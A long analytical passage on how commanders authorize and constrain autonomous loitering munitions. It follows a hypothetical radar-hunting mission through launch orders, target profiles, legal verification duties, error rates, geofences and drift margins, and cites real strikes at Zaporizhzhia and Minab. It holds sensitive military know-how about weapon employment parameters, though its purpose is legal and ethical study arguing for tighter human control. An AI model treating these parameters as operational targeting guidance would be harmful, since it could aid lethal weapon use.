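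The main argument for authorizing launches at a high level is that higher headquarters have more information. A division knows more than a brigade about neighbouring units, aircraft and other operations in the area, and it usually has more lawyers and intelligence staff. It can also see the combined effect of several brigades' requests. If five brigades each send one munition into adjoining boxes, the brigade commanders might not realize that together they have covered 500 square kilometres with weapons searching for targets.

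A mobile radar can move while a launch request waits for approval from a higher headquarters. The enemy jamming that makes an autonomous weapon attractive may also cut the brigade off from that headquarters. Seniority doesn't guarantee careful judgment either, since a general who receives sixty requests in an afternoon may give each one less thought than a colonel gives to a single box.

A sensible compromise is for the division to set limits within which the brigade may authorize launches, and to decide any exceptions itself. The brigade could release one munition against radars in open country for up to an hour, but would need the division's approval for a larger area, a longer search or a search area containing a village. Blycha and colleagues also suggest requiring several designated officers to approve some types of engagement, so that one compromised component cannot authorize force.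 The extra approvals would be worth the delay for an attack deep behind enemy lines, but probably not for a brigade trying to hit a radar before it drives away.

### Whether planning supplies the human judgment

Deveraux wants policy to affirm that when a staff trained and certified on these weapons plans a legal engagement, its planning satisfies the "appropriate" human judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires for a launch. He also wants to redefine the "loop", as in "human in the loop", to include the design of the weapon and all the decisions about its use, which would mean that a human is always in the loop.

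Under the redefinition, every weapon is under human control because humans designed it and chose to send it, so a reckless order passes the test as easily as a careful one. Certification shows that the staff understand the munition, and platform approval shows that it works, but neither shows that anyone has looked properly at this box on this afternoon. At 13:55 in the radar mission, a competent staff had finished its plan while the commander was still undecided. Deveraux says that a commander's explicit authority must back the decision to use the weapon. That requirement does more to ensure judgment than the staff's certificates do, and any policy based on his proposal should state it in the same sentence as the certification requirement.

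*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), by a former deputy secretary of defense, proposes that human judgment is sufficient when the engagement is "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". After that decision, the weapon may complete the sequence without supervision, but it must stay within authorized bounds of space and time. The person who authorizes the attack must know enough about the weapon's performance, the intended target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.

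Work's best argument is practical. The CBU-105, an American air-dropped bomb, releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each picks its own target within seconds. A force would need 40 operators, each watching one submunition, to approve or stop every attack. Work also fears that requiring real-time supervision in all cases would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which could do more harm to civilians.

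The example fits a loitering munition less well. The CBU-105 optimally covers an area of about 460 metres by 150 metres, and a human has already selected the group of vehicles inside it. The brigade's box is more than a thousand times larger, and the search may last forty minutes. Work's own history includes a closer comparison, LOCAAS, a small munition that the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War and that could search about 160 square kilometres for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because Pentagon leaders feared unintended engagements, especially as the search area or duration grew. Every LOCAAS attack would also have started with a deliberate human decision, so the leaders were evidently worried about what could happen between that decision and the strike.

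Planners can foresee only some of what a weapon will encounter. The nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. An order can reduce this problem by permitting attack only in situations that the commander considered. This protects against surprises that the munition can detect, such as an unfamiliar signal, but not against harm to a clinic that opened yesterday next to the target radar, if the munition's sensor registers only radar emissions. The commander can reduce that risk by choosing a smaller box or a shorter window, or by relying on a more recent reconnaissance flight, and should not launch if the remaining risk is too high.

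Planning comes closest to being enough when everything in the area is a lawful target. Deveraux cites a 2018 American working paper that compares an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire at the same complex. Planning is less adequate for a square of countryside containing a farmhouse, which may not be a lawful target.

### Devitt's advance control directive

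In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that will act when humans cannot intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, which records the treatments a patient would accept or refuse, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, in case the patient can no longer decide. Commanders would prepare the control directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would also rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast events and speeding up long, dull ones so that people could follow what the system does.

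The document would describe the weapon, the conditions in which it works and the types of mission it may carry out. It would set out the legal framework, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, safety procedures, and what to do with a damaged machine. It would make the manufacturer responsible for the functions it designed and the commander responsible for the behaviour he or she authorized. It would also specify the records the system must keep.

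A launch order resembles a medical directive in a few important ways. In both cases a person decides in advance what others will do, someone may die as a result, and the person who decided remains responsible. Both also depend on good information. Devitt points out that a medical directive carries more legal weight when the patient has had sustained conversations with expert doctors, and that misleading or insufficient information can undermine its validity. By the same reasoning, a commander whose staff left the farmhouse off the map has not fully authorized an attack near it.

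Devitt acknowledges that the evidence from medicine is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some groups, such as patients with dementia, but many studies have found no link between them and important outcomes, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways nobody discussed. She replies that planners can limit a machine to a subset of functions, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. This helps somewhat, but a machine can still misidentify a vehicle or malfunction, so the munition still needs an interlock.

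Other differences count against the analogy. A patient decides about his or her own body, whereas a commander decides about people who have agreed to nothing. Devitt accepts that commanders may run no physical risk, but says they still face legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused wrongful harm. This gives a commander a reason to be careful, but it does not replace the consent of the people in the farmhouse. A relative or doctor can normally interpret a medical directive at the bedside, but nobody can do this for a munition that is out of contact. Unlike a patient, who cannot cancel the illness, a commander can decide not to launch, and should do so if nobody can write an adequate directive.

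Devitt's list describes a capability and the types of mission it may perform, so a single directive might cover many launches, but each launch still needs its own order.

### The order for the radar mission

The brigade commander has now heard that the neighbouring unit will stay out of the box until 15:00 and decides to attack. The order might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The brigade commander, by name and post |
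| Source of authority | This morning's division order, which delegates release against radars only, for up to one hour per launch, and forbids further delegation |
| Mission | Destroy an air-defence radar before friendly aircraft fly through the valley tomorrow |
| Target profile | One named model of mobile air-defence radar, while transmitting; no other vehicles and no people |
| Engagement area | The 10 km by 10 km square, except the corner that contains the town |
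| Flight path | In from the west over open ground; no attacks on the way |
| Time window | 14:00 to 14:40 today, for both launch and attack |
| Number of munitions | One, for a single engagement |
| Time without contact | Up to 40 minutes |
| Reason for autonomous use | Enemy jamming will probably cut the link, and crewed aircraft cannot safely enter the area |
| Facts relied on | No friendly troops in the box before 15:00; farmhouse empty when a drone passed at 13:30 |
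| Abort conditions | A recall order; doubt about the munition's own position; a signal that does not clearly match the profile; no target by 14:40 |
| Action on abort | Do not attack; fly to the designated empty ground and disarm |

Some of these entries are easy to leave out. If the order doesn't state the number of munitions, a launcher could fire its whole rack on one valid order. The mission matters because proportionality depends on it, and Cherry and Johnson note that a commander's approval remains valid only if the attack stays proportionate until the moment it happens. The order lists the facts the commander relied on so that the staff know which changes should make them call the commander.

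The reason for autonomous use also matters legally. In Cherry and Johnson's view, the law would forbid an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one could achieve the same effect with less harm to civilians and without undue risk to friendly forces. A staff that cannot state this reason in the order should probably choose another weapon.

The munition needs the order as an authorization record that software can read. Blycha and colleagues propose that planners draft in the ordinary format of a military order and pair its paragraphs with fixed rules, each stating a condition and what it permits or forbids. The officer's approval would put both into effect and record who set the limits. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper, so the design has not yet been tried on the hard cases. Coordinates and times are easy to write as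 rules, but the value of destroying a radar before tomorrow's flight is not, and people will have to keep judging it. The text and the record may also differ. If a planner types 16:40 into the record and 14:40 into the text, the commander may approve one window and the munition receive another. The approval screen should therefore show the commander the limits that the munition will apply.

### Coalition restrictions

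In a coalition, authority may come from more than one government. States often lend forces to a multinational command with national caveats, which are restrictions on what those forces may do. A multinational division commander could order a brigade to launch, but could not grant a permission that the brigade's government had withheld. If one partner supplies the munition and another supplies the targeting data, both partners' restrictions may apply.

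Allies also describe the human role differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, lists the American phrase about human judgment alongside the United Kingdom's requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British doctrine also uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Partners could agree on all of these phrases and still disagree about a munition that loses its link for forty minutes. They would do better to agree on specific fields of the order, such as the maximum time without contact.

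Blycha and colleagues propose recording each country's caveats in a shared agreement that both countries' systems check before acting. This could prevent an honest mistake, though governments may not want to show allies their exact rules of engagement. The combined restrictions may also rule out every possible launch. If one partner requires a continuous link and another requires radio silence over the box, the brigade will have to use a different weapon.

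### Australia's Accountable Officer

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions. That officer may delegate authority down the chain of command but remains accountable, and staff must document each delegation. When a capability moves to a new stage of its life, such as from acquisition into service, accountability passes to a new officer. The outgoing officer must first document the technology's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor.

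This rule helps counter the familiar defence that everyone was involved and nobody was in charge. But it ties the officer to a stage in a capability's life, and its examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. For a munition in service, the Accountable Officer could be an official in Canberra who has never heard of the radar mission. The policy also holds all officials accountable for their own contributions, so the brigade commander would still answer for the launch. Blycha and colleagues would connect the Accountable Officer to the commander by recording the officer at the top of the chain of delegations and each narrower grant of authority beneath. The issuer's name on the order would complete the chain.

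The White House memorandum of June 2026 uses similar language for a different purpose. It keeps commanders at every level "responsible and accountable" in a sentence about Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

The Australian policy also requires the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* calls that standard unachievable in practice for electronic-warfare systems that learn in the field. The objection is fair for a jammer that has to adapt to new enemy signals within minutes. It is a weaker reason to relax the rule for a lethal munition. If the munition can change how it recognizes a radar after the commander has signed the order, the target profile in the order may no longer describe what the munition will attack.

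## Limiting the weapon to a target

The brigade commander's order allows an attack on any transmitting radar of one named model inside the box. The commander could instead have named one particular radar, or a point on the map. The choice determines how much the commander knows about the target at launch and how much the weapon has to work out afterwards.

### An object, a point or a class

A commander can name one identified object as the target only after somebody has found it. Suppose a reconnaissance drone spots a radar in a quarry, an analyst confirms what it is and the commander orders an attack on that radar. The weapon may still need a sensor for the end of its flight. An anti-radiation missile, for instance, corrects its aim by homing in on the radar's signal. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University of Exeter, does not count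 this as selecting a target, because a person has already chosen the radar. The missile can still do unintended harm. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody supervises such a missile after launch, and that the radar it finds might be on top of a school or a hospital.

A weapon that flies to coordinates has even less to work out. A satellite-guided bomb or a cruise missile goes to the point its planners chose and explodes, whatever is there when it arrives. This suits bridges and bunkers, but mobile radars can drive away while the weapon is in the air.

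To name a class, the commander approves a target profile and an area to search. The munition then picks the individual object.

| Target named as | What the commander knows at launch | What the weapon works out later | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identified object | Which object it is, and roughly where | Whether the thing its sensor detects is that object | Homing in on a similar object nearby |
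| Coordinates | The exact place, and what was there at the last look | Nothing about the target | Hitting whatever has replaced the target |
| A class of objects | The kind of object and the area to search | Which objects fit the profile, and which one to attack | Attacking something that only resembles the target |

The same hardware can fall into more than one row. If an operator widens a homing missile's search so that it may attack any radar of a given type in an area, the operator has named a class of targets. With the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition, the pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb. Sari writes that its manufacturer, Rafael, leaves it to the user's policy and rules of engagement whether a bomb that cannot find its own target may attack another. A launch order for such a weapon should therefore specify whether it may attack a substitute, and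 substitution should be prohibited unless the order permits it.

### What goes into a target profile

The simplest target profiles describe a signal. Before launching a Harpy, operators load it with a library of hostile air-defence radar signatures. The munition flies to its search area, circles, compares each signal it picks up with the library and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the munition breaks off the attack. Sari considers this a modest delegation because the Harpy detects hostile radar emissions, the feature that defines the class of lawful targets.

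A camera gives less direct evidence. Image-recognition software learns from examples which shapes and textures radar vehicles usually have, but these are only proxies for what makes such a vehicle a lawful target. A lorry carrying a folded crane may have several of the same shapes and textures.

The profile also needs a threshold, which sets how closely an object must match before the weapon may attack. Armies already write comparable rules for people to follow. NATO doctrine uses "target selection standards", which prescribe how accurate and timely a detection must be. They cover, for example, the error in the target's location, its minimum size and whether it is moving. A staff could write these standards into the authorization record, together with its attack guidance on which targets to hit first. In the radar mission, the record might require the munition to ignore any signal that it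 cannot locate to within 50 metres, and to give priority to the radar nearest the valley that friendly aircraft will use tomorrow. Software would apply these rules, including any badly chosen ones, as consistently at the end of a long search as at the beginning, whereas a tired crew might not.

### Who verifies the target, and when

Sari divides the duty to verify a target under Additional Protocol I into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether the target meets the legal definition, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target. He calls the last task "individuation".

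In a NATO headquarters, several groups of people share this work. Analysts locate and describe a possible target and put the intelligence into a folder. Others check its quality. Reviewers then validate the target by considering whether an attack would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and the commander approves it. All of them work from the folder, perhaps weeks before the attack. Just before firing, the crew identifies the real object that the folder describes. The duty lasts until that moment, and it can fall on quite junior people. Under the British manual, it extends from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative.

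In Sari's analysis, an approved profile is therefore not enough on its own. When the commander approves the radar profile, that settles the legal question for the class, but the duty concerns the particular object. Someone who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives still has to determine whether the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Nobody can identify the particular object at 14:00, because nobody has found a radar yet, so the munition has to do it at 14:30.

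Sari thinks the law can permit this. The Protocol places the duty on people but, in his reading, does not require them to carry out every task themselves. It also requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that a person or an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. A weapon that does not attack when a match falls below its threshold applies that presumption. But he thinks people must verify the target themselves if they could feasibly do so more reliably, unless involving them would take so long that the delay outweighed the protection.

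The ICRC holds the main opposing view, that people must judge lawfulness themselves. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must do so beforehand. As Sari describes the position, the attack begins at activation, and the user must assess in advance every strike that could happen anywhere in the area during the whole period. On this view, machines may perform technical tasks, but the status of a person or object can depend on context and values that no generalized profile captures.

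This position's strongest point is that a match can confirm only what the profile already contains. When the munition matches a signal to the profile, no person has checked whether something else about that particular radar makes the attack unlawful. Calling the match "verification" could make this omission harder to notice. A commander who must answer in advance for every possible strike also has good reason to keep the class of targets narrow.

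Sari replies that a commander cannot classify an object that nobody has found. If only people may classify targets, and they must do it before activation, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. This is a serious problem for the ICRC, though it may be able to answer it. The law requires only what is feasible, and a commander who has good evidence that an area of sea contains only enemy warships has arguably verified all of them without choosing among them. The argument is much weaker for countryside with ordinary traffic. Sari would look at how well the matcher works there, while the ICRC would want the commander to change the mission until they could make a sound judgment in advance.

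The same timing problem affects proportionality. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage until there is a particular target in a particular place. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person to decide, or designers could program it to break off whenever it detects a possible danger to civilians. They could also try to automate the judgment, but almost all experts agree that current AI cannot make it. A munition that has lost its link cannot consult anyone, and the brigade's munition cannot detect civilians because it senses only radar signals. The commander therefore has to deal with the farmhouse in the order.

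### How many matches would be wrong

How well a matcher works depends on where the force uses it. Suppose the brigade considers a version of its munition with a camera, which could find radars that are switched off. In this example, with invented numbers, the box holds 4 radars and 400 other vehicles. The matcher recognizes 95% of the radars and wrongly matches 1% of the other vehicles.

If the munition examined everything in the box, it would on average match 3.8 radars (95% of 4) and 4 other vehicles (1% of 400). The share of wrong matches is

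4 ÷ (3.8 + 4) ≈ 51%.

The munition can dive only once. If it encounters vehicles in no particular order and attacks the first match, it has roughly an even chance of hitting the wrong thing. This is because the other vehicles outnumber the radars by a hundred to one, so a small error rate among them produces as many matches as the radars do. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the matcher is right about 99% of the time on the 404 vehicles in the box.

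| Radars | Other vehicles | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 3.8 | 4 | 51% |
| 4 | 40 | 3.8 | 0.4 | about 10% |
| 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 4 | 81% |
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

With 40 other vehicles, about one in ten of the same matcher's matches is wrong. With a single radar in the busy box, four in five are wrong. If the intelligence was mistaken and there are no radars, every match is wrong, and the munition's software will not detect the error.

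A stricter threshold would reduce wrong matches, but the munition would also miss more radars. Suppose it cut the wrong matches to 0.1% of the other vehicles but caused the munition to miss three radars in ten. In the busy box the munition would then match 2.8 radars and 0.4 other vehicles, so about 13% of its matches would be wrong. It would also more often return without attacking. Setting the threshold means trading military advantage against civilian risk, so the commander should set it, or at least know how an engineer has set it.

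The law sets no agreed error rate. Sari reports that Norway's manual requires a target to be more likely lawful than not, that France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and that the British manual gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". He argues that the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. If nearly all the other vehicles were civilian, an attack in the busy box would narrowly fail even the Norwegian test, because slightly more than half of the matches would be unlawful targets. If most were army lorries, many of the wrong matches might be lawful targets, though the order did not allow the munition to attack them.

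An average error rate can also mislead. The four wrong matches may all be the same model of refrigerated van, which the software mistakes for a radar every time. If a local dairy owns thirty of them, 1% is far too low an error rate for this box. Testers can measure the matcher's error rates before fielding, but the staff planning the mission has to find out what is on the roads there.

The same weapon can therefore be acceptable in one mission and unacceptable in another. The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column, draws a similar conclusion from air defence, where commanders set a "weapons control status". Under "weapons free", crews may engage anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may engage only what they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", they may fire only in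 self-defence or on a specific order. The column would allow one of the looser settings for an autonomous weapon hunting warships in the Taiwan Strait and require "hold" in central Tehran. This is sensible, but it assumes that few civilian ships would be in the strait. A staff would have to check that assumption, because merchant ships would count among the "other vehicles".

### When people identify the target

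People also fire on the wrong targets. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) recalls a battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting for twenty hours, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

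All the information Ramos had pointed the same way. Agreement between reports is weaker evidence when one report influences the next, and men who have just heard that the enemy is close may mistake any movement for the enemy. The Danish military manual, which Sari cites, calls for several types of intelligence on a target, preferably independent of each other. The same caution applies to software. If a camera wrongly matches a vehicle twice in ten seconds, both errors probably have the same cause.

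Ramos concludes that people should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, where civilians, rubble and camouflage make scenes hard to interpret. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places such as the open ocean. He also says software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. His story supports the software suggestion better than it supports his conclusion, because a skilled and experienced human made the mistake. Still, that person learned of it from a panicked radio call and immediately took responsibility. Nobody can radio a munition that is out of contact, and if the fault is in the profile, every munition carrying it may repeat the mistake.

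### What a profile leaves out

A profile can contain only what a sensor can measure, while a target's legal status often depends on something else.

A soldier who has surrendered may look much the same to a sensor as he did a minute earlier. The ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons designed to attack people would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, and might violate the ban on giving "no quarter", meaning refusing to spare those who surrender. The radar mission excludes people as targets, but a radar has a crew. If the crew switches the radar off before surrendering, the munition will not attack, because the order permits an attack only "while transmitting". If they leave it running and walk out with a white flag, the munition will still attack.

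Armies also buy the same kinds of lorries, boats and fuel tanks that civilians use, and training a weapon on more pictures of lorries will not enable it to tell what one is carrying. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as warships and air-defence radars, and exclude objects that become military only through their use.

Even an object of that kind can change status. Friendly troops might capture one of the radars at noon and switch it on to see how it works. Its signal would still match the profile at 14:30. A better sensor would not help, because the munition would be identifying the radar correctly. The staff would have to learn of the capture and cancel or change the order.

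### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarized a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Operators reportedly sent the drone towards that filling station, and software on board, trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks, then chose what to hit. The drone flew into a wall short of the station while trying to get over a block of flats, and the explosion killed people who had taken cover underneath.

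Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, a Romanian report on the newspaper's findings, says the previous generation of AI-guided drones needed a pilot to confirm the target and used the software only for the last few hundred metres. Tom's Hardware notes that Russia had already spent months testing the V2U as a drone that picks its own targets. A researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, called the July strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting. Ukraine's former defence minister told the newspaper that Ukraine, too, had recently tested a fully autonomous system, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

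The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it (Outlook India, 2026). It is still fairly strong evidence of autonomy. The drones in the group gave off no radio traffic, and the recovered computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the types of object the drones had been trained to attack.

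The order reportedly combined a place with a class of target. The operators knew which filling station they were attacking, and the software chose the aim point. The drone hit a building on the way, which a perfect target profile would not have prevented, so a faulty match does not seem to have caused the deaths. A perfect match would also not have been enough to make the attack lawful. A filling station in a city is normally a civilian object, although supplying an army could make it a military objective. A camera that recognizes propane tanks cannot show who uses the gas, so somebody had to establish that before launch.

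### Out-of-date target data

An order can come from the right commander and name a permitted target, yet rely on a description that is years out of date. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. People had selected and approved the target.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, says walls separated it from the compound by around 2017, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. The main American targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according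 to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

Some staff also expected the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software that helps the US military organize targeting information, to catch old or conflicting intelligence. The software did not, and its maker, Palantir, says the company is not responsible for the underlying data. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

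An autonomous munition has this weakness too, because it relies on the data its staff loads. A commander who approves "the radar site at these coordinates" is relying on somebody's past observation of a radar site. Sari notes that under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, forces must still verify a target after putting it on an approved list, and must keep reassessing it until they attack. Target profiles can also become outdated, because an enemy may modify its radars or change their signals.

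One remedy is to record when each fact was last observed and set a maximum age for it. The launcher's computer could then refuse any launch that relied on older facts. A warning alone may not be enough. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's targeting software had displayed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence before the Minab strike, and officials had ignored them for "expediency". A hard block would have slowed the forces, which were attacking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, but the block is meant to cause that delay when it could prevent the most dangerous errors.

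In the radar mission, the oldest important information is probably a drone's observation at 13:30 that the farmhouse was empty. That observation will be 30 minutes old at launch and 70 minutes old when the window closes. If a family could drive home in that time, the commander should send the drone past again just before launch or keep the munition away from the farmhouse.

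## Limiting the weapon to a place and a time

The drone's observation of the farmhouse matters only because the farmhouse is inside the engagement area, and it becomes less reliable with every minute the munition stays in the air. The commander chooses the engagement area and a time window, which determine how many places like the farmhouse the order covers and for how many minutes. The munition must then stay within both limits without help.

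### How the munition applies the limits

The authorization record stores the box as the coordinates of its corners. The munition's navigation system estimates its position, normally from satellite signals. If those fail, it can work out its position from the last reliable one by measuring its turns and accelerations, although small errors then add up. Software continually compares the estimated position with the stored corners, and the clock with the start and end of the time window.

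For an attack, the target's position matters more than the munition's. A munition just inside the eastern edge of the authorized area could detect a radar two kilometres outside that area, so the software has to estimate the radar's position and check whether it is inside the boundary.

The time limit raises a similar problem, because the order's window covers the attack as well as the launch. A munition flying at 30 metres per second takes 100 seconds to reach a radar 3 km away, so one that detects the radar at 14:39 would arrive after the window closes and must not attack. The clock will hardly drift in forty minutes, but a planner who enters local time into a system that expects Coordinated Universal Time can shift the window by an hour or more.

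The record also needs to state what the weapon does when it reaches the limit of its area or its time. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, describes fail-safe mechanisms that make a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a specific area when it leaves its limits. The brigade's munition turns back at the edge of the area where it may fly, and at 14:40 it goes to the designated empty ground and disarms.

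### Where it may fly and where it may attack

The area where the munition may fly should be larger than the area where it may attack, because the munition has to reach the box from the launcher and needs room to turn. Deveraux's plan for a protective "bubble" of drones has one zone that the swarm may cross and a second in which it may scan and attack. In the radar mission, the munition may cross the open ground west of the box but may not attack anything there.

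A weapon can endanger the people it flies over even when it is forbidden to attack. A strict engagement boundary around the filling station in Zaporizhzhia would not have saved the people who died in July, because the drone crashed before it reached the station. When the staff draw the flight area, they should consider where the weapon might crash.

Inside the engagement area, the staff can mark protected sites where the munition may not attack. Boulanin and colleagues suggest marking schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be. The technique dates from at least 2018, when the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a paper for the UN talks, mentioned a remotely operated gun mount for vehicles with programmable no-fire zones. A munition can avoid only the sites that somebody has recorded, so marking sites does not protect a new clinic that nobody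 has recorded yet.

### Range, drift and traffic

One might expect a small munition with a short flight time to need no stored boundary. At 30 metres per second for 40 minutes, or 2,400 seconds, the brigade's munition can fly

30 × 2,400 = 72,000 m = 72 km.

If the weapon crossed the western edge of the box and flew straight, it would leave by the eastern edge in less than six minutes. LOCAAS, an American munition that the Pentagon never fielded, had a related problem. Work writes that it could fly out as far as 70 miles, and that it could search a larger area when targets were closer because it had more fuel left.

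The stored boundary is only as good as the position estimate. Suppose that jamming blocks the satellite signals from launch, and that the estimate then drifts by up to 20 metres a minute. After 40 minutes the munition could be 800 metres from where its software places it. To be sure of attacking only inside the box, it has to keep its attacks 800 metres inside every edge. The usable square is then

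10 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 8.4 km on each side, or about 71 square kilometres.

The margin rules out almost 30% of the box, even before the staff subtracts the corner with the town. If the munition can locate a radar only to within 50 metres, that error adds to the margin and leaves about 69 square kilometres. Real drift is rarely so steady, so engineers would have to use flight tests to set the margin.

The software can widen the margin over time instead of applying all of it from the start. If *t* is the number of minutes since the last reliable position, the usable area in square kilometres is (10 − 0.04*t*)². After ten minutes, the usable area is still about 92 square kilometres.

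Possible drift shrinks the usable box and also enlarges the forbidden area around each protected site. If the commander wants no attack within 200 metres of the farmhouse, the forbidden circle covers about 0.13 square kilometres without drift. With 800 metres of possible drift, the radius has to be one kilometre and the circle covers 3.1 square kilometres, 25 times as much. The circles around a dozen scattered farmhouses could take up about half of the usable box.

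The length of the time window also affects how many vehicles the weapon encounters. For example, the version of the munition with a camera might be in a quiet box with 40 other vehicles at 14:00, with three more entering every minute. It could encounter 40 + (3 × 40) = 160 vehicles in 40 minutes, compared with 40 + (3 × 10) = 70 in ten minutes. At a wrong-match rate of 1%, it would wrongly match an average of 1.6 vehicles in the long window and 0.7 in the short one.

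| Length of window | Distance flown | Margin for drift at the end | Usable box at the end | Other vehicles met | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 18 km | 200 m | 92 sq km | 70 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 20 minutes | 36 km | 400 m | 85 sq km | 100 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 40 minutes | 72 km | 800 m | 71 sq km | 160 | 1.6 | 80% |

Cutting the window to a quarter of its length removes a little more than half of the expected wrong matches, because 40 of the vehicles were there from the start. The figures assume that the munition examines every vehicle and that its errors are independent. In practice, a munition that flies only 18 km would probably miss part of the box, making both a wrong match and a successful attack less likely. A commander who wants a ten-minute window therefore needs better intelligence about where the radars are, and can then also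 draw a smaller box.

### Earlier weapons

Armed forces relied on limits of place and time long before weapons could carry digital maps. The American "Fido" torpedo, first used in combat in May 1943, detected the sound of German submarines and steered towards it. The Bat, a radar-guided glide bomb, attacked ships in 1945. According to Work, both belong to the class of weapons that home in on targets selected by people. Physical limits confined them further, since Fido could detect sound only within a certain range and the Bat had no engine, so it could stay in the air only until it had lost its height.

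The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, was much less restricted. A crew fired it towards a ship beyond the horizon. If it found nothing on arrival, it searched the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since the launch. Doubling the flight time quadrupled this area. The Navy also based the area on where the enemy might be, which didn't account for who else might be there. The Navy never used the missile in combat and later withdrew it.

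Newer radar-hunting munitions can fly for much longer. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a description of the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours over an area that a person has designated. At the speed of the brigade's munition, it would fly nearly 1,000 km in that time. The description suggests that such munitions, with specific limits on their range, could be a model for controlling autonomous weapons without human monitoring. But even if the munition stays within its area, nine hours is a long time to rely on what the staff knew at launch.

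Mines are the weapons most strictly limited to a place, because most of them cannot move. CAPTOR, an American mine fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water, where it listened for hostile submarines and fired a torpedo at them. Work considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, because the mine did not attack surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Few places on land offer such favorable conditions.

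Mines stay dangerous after they are laid, however, and for more than a century treaties have limited how long they may remain so. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must deactivate the rest so that no more than one in a thousand of all the mines still works after 120 days.

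These figures allow for some failures of the expiry mechanism. Out of 10,000 mines that barely met the standard, 1,000 would still be intact after 30 days. The munition's instruction to disarm at 14:40 will also fail occasionally, so it needs a backup that does not depend on the same clock and software.

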